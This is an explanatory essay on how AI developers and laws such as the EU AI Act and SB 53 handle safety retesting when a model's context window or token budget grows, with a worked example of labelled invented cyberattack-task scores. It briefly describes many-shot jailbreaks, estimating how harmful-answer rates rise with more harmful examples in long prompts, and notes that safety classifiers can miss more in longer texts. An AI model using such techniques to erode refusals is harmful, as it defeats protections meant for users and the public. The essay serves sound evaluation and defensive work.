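OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how one company applies the European and Californian rules. For a model that falls under the AI Act, OpenAI will update its safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the basis for accepting the risks. Examples include more training, as well as changes in how people use the model or how OpenAI builds it into its systems that materially increase risk. Such changes could include a longer context window on the same weights.

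OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Between full assessments, it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. So a longer context window would lead to a new test only if someone at OpenAI already suspected it mattered.

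The same document serves as OpenAI's published safety framework under SB 53, but its rule about updating reports applies only to models covered by the EU's act. According to Williams and Freund, SB 53 also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk, so developers have to revisit that risk even if no model has changed. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. These laws build on frameworks that companies write themselves, so a clear rule about context length could start in those frameworks.

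### Reporting a curve

A single score can't show whether a model would do better with more tokens. AISI therefore proposes that evaluators run the same tests at several token budgets and publish the score at each one. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the model can probably do more than the test showed.

AISI is also working on what it calls minimum informative budgets. Evaluators would raise the token budget until further increases no longer help the model solve harder tasks, so that they can tell a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of tasks with 1 million tokens, 30% with 10 million, 38% with 50 million and 39% with 100 million. A test at 10 million tokens would understate what the model can do on these tasks, while a test at 50 million would show nearly all of it.

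That budget applies only to one model, one kind of task and one way of running the agent. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens at which scores peaked had generally grown over time. Scores that level off with a 200,000-token window might keep rising with a million-token window.

For safety decisions, an evaluator could report the smallest budget at which a model reaches a danger threshold. A model that can carry out a serious attack for $50 requires different protections from one that needs $500,000. The developer could also use this figure to estimate when falling prices will make the attack affordable.

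Developers have begun to publish such curves. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI shows how results change with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers. A similar curve for context length would show results on the same tasks at 50,000, 200,000 and a million tokens. AISI is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs with smaller budgets, which would make these curves much more practical.

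### The case against testing after every change

Testing every combination of settings would be expensive. Three window sizes, five numbers of examples and four budgets make 60 configurations. AISI reported an average cost of about $10 an attempt for its cyber tests. At that rate, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800 per configuration, or about $468,000 for all 60. A leading developer could afford that for one area of risk, but some evidence takes much more than computing time. OpenAI's framework mentions laboratory studies in biology, which need specialists and take far longer to organise than automated tests.

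Tests can also take longer than the gap between releases. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months apart while that policy was in force. A developer that repeated a full assessment after every change to the settings could still be testing an old configuration when the next model was ready.

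Testing more often doesn't necessarily make the tests better. Anthropic's early policy called for testing every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late so its teams could improve their elicitation, and it later reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

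On many tasks, the extra tests would find almost nothing. AISI found that scores on medical questions stopped rising within the usual token budget, and the newer agents in the compaction experiments did about as well with short contexts as with longer ones. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

Requiring a full assessment after every change to a setting could also discourage honesty, because developers would have a reason to describe changes as minor. Williams and Freund describe a similar problem in Anthropic's old policy, under which admitting that a model had reached a higher threshold could force the company to add expensive protections or pause.

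These are good arguments against a full assessment after every change, but they don't apply to a short test when the window grows beyond the tested size. Google DeepMind already uses lighter versions of its tests to check whether a model needs a full assessment, and OpenAI's framework for the European and Californian rules allows for something similar. Both companies could add a longer window to the events that trigger such a check. They could also avoid most repeat tests by assessing each model at the longest window it accepts, even if customers get a shorter one at first.

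### A worked example: from 200,000 tokens to a million

Suppose a developer has assessed a model with a 200,000-token window and wants to offer a million-token window with the same weights. The next table shows which tests the developer should repeat.

| Test | Repeat? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions on dangerous subjects | A sample | To confirm that the change hasn't affected short prompts |
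| Dangerous tasks that draw on many documents | Yes | The model can compare five times as much material at once |
| Dangerous skills learned from examples | Yes | Five times as many examples fit |
| Long agent tasks, such as simulated cyberattacks | Yes | The agent can keep more of its history in full |
| Refusals, with and without many-shot jailbreaks | Yes | Refusals can change with length, and attackers can add examples |
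| Safety classifiers | Yes | They can miss more, or raise more false alarms, in longer texts |
| Rules given early in a session | Yes | Sessions can run for longer before compaction |

The developer should vary the context window, the number of examples and the token budget separately, or it won't know which of them caused a change. A fixed token budget makes it hard to isolate the effect of adding examples. Suppose each worked example takes 2,000 tokens and each step by the agent adds 2,000 more. With 50 million tokens and no compaction, the agent can take about 179 steps with 50 examples in its prompt, but only 85 with 250 examples, because it rereads all of them at every step. The extra examples could then seem to hurt performance only because they left the agent fewer steps.

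It is better to fix the number of steps in these comparisons and record how many tokens each run uses. The next table shows invented results for 100 simulated cyberattack tasks. The developer's threshold for stronger protections is 50%. The table has no rows with 250 examples in the smaller window because the examples would take up 500,000 tokens.

| Window | Examples | Steps allowed | Tasks solved |
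|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 50 | 200 | 30% |
| 200,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 38% |
| 1 million | 50 | 200 | 33% |
| 1 million | 50 | 1,000 | 42% |
| 1 million | 250 | 200 | 36% |
| 1 million | 250 | 1,000 | 51% |

The original assessment used 200 steps and found a margin of 20 points. But customers could already let the agent take 1,000 steps, which raises its score to 38%, so the real margin was at most 12 points even before the context window changed.

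With 200 steps, the larger window adds 3 points and the extra examples add another 3. Adding these to the 8 points from more steps would give 44%, still below the threshold. But when the developer combines all three changes, the model solves 51%. The short set of tests should therefore include at least one run with every setting at its maximum.

A score below 50% wouldn't be conclusive either. If the 100 tasks are a sample of the attacks that concern the developer, a score of 44% has a margin of error of about 10 points in each direction, so the true figure could be above the threshold. A score of 38% could mean a true figure of nearly 48%, and if the developer also expects better agent software to add 5 points before the next assessment, it should treat that score as having reached the threshold too. It should do the same if the score is still rising steeply at the largest setting, unless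 it has good evidence of where the score will level off.

The developer also needs a limit on how often its protections may fail. Suppose the model gives a particular harmful answer 1% of the time when the prompt contains 200,000 tokens of harmful examples. Under the power law described earlier, with α at 0.5 and no floor, five times as many examples would raise this to about 13%. The developer should check the prediction with real prompts, and test both the model alone and the complete service with its filters on.

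If the tests show that the margin is gone, the developer can keep the 200,000-token limit for most customers while it carries out a full assessment or improves its filters, and it could offer the longer window to customers it has vetted. A company that releases a model's weights can't limit the window this way, because anyone who downloads them can lengthen it by rescaling the positions. It has to run the long tests before the release, at lengths well beyond the window it plans to advertise.
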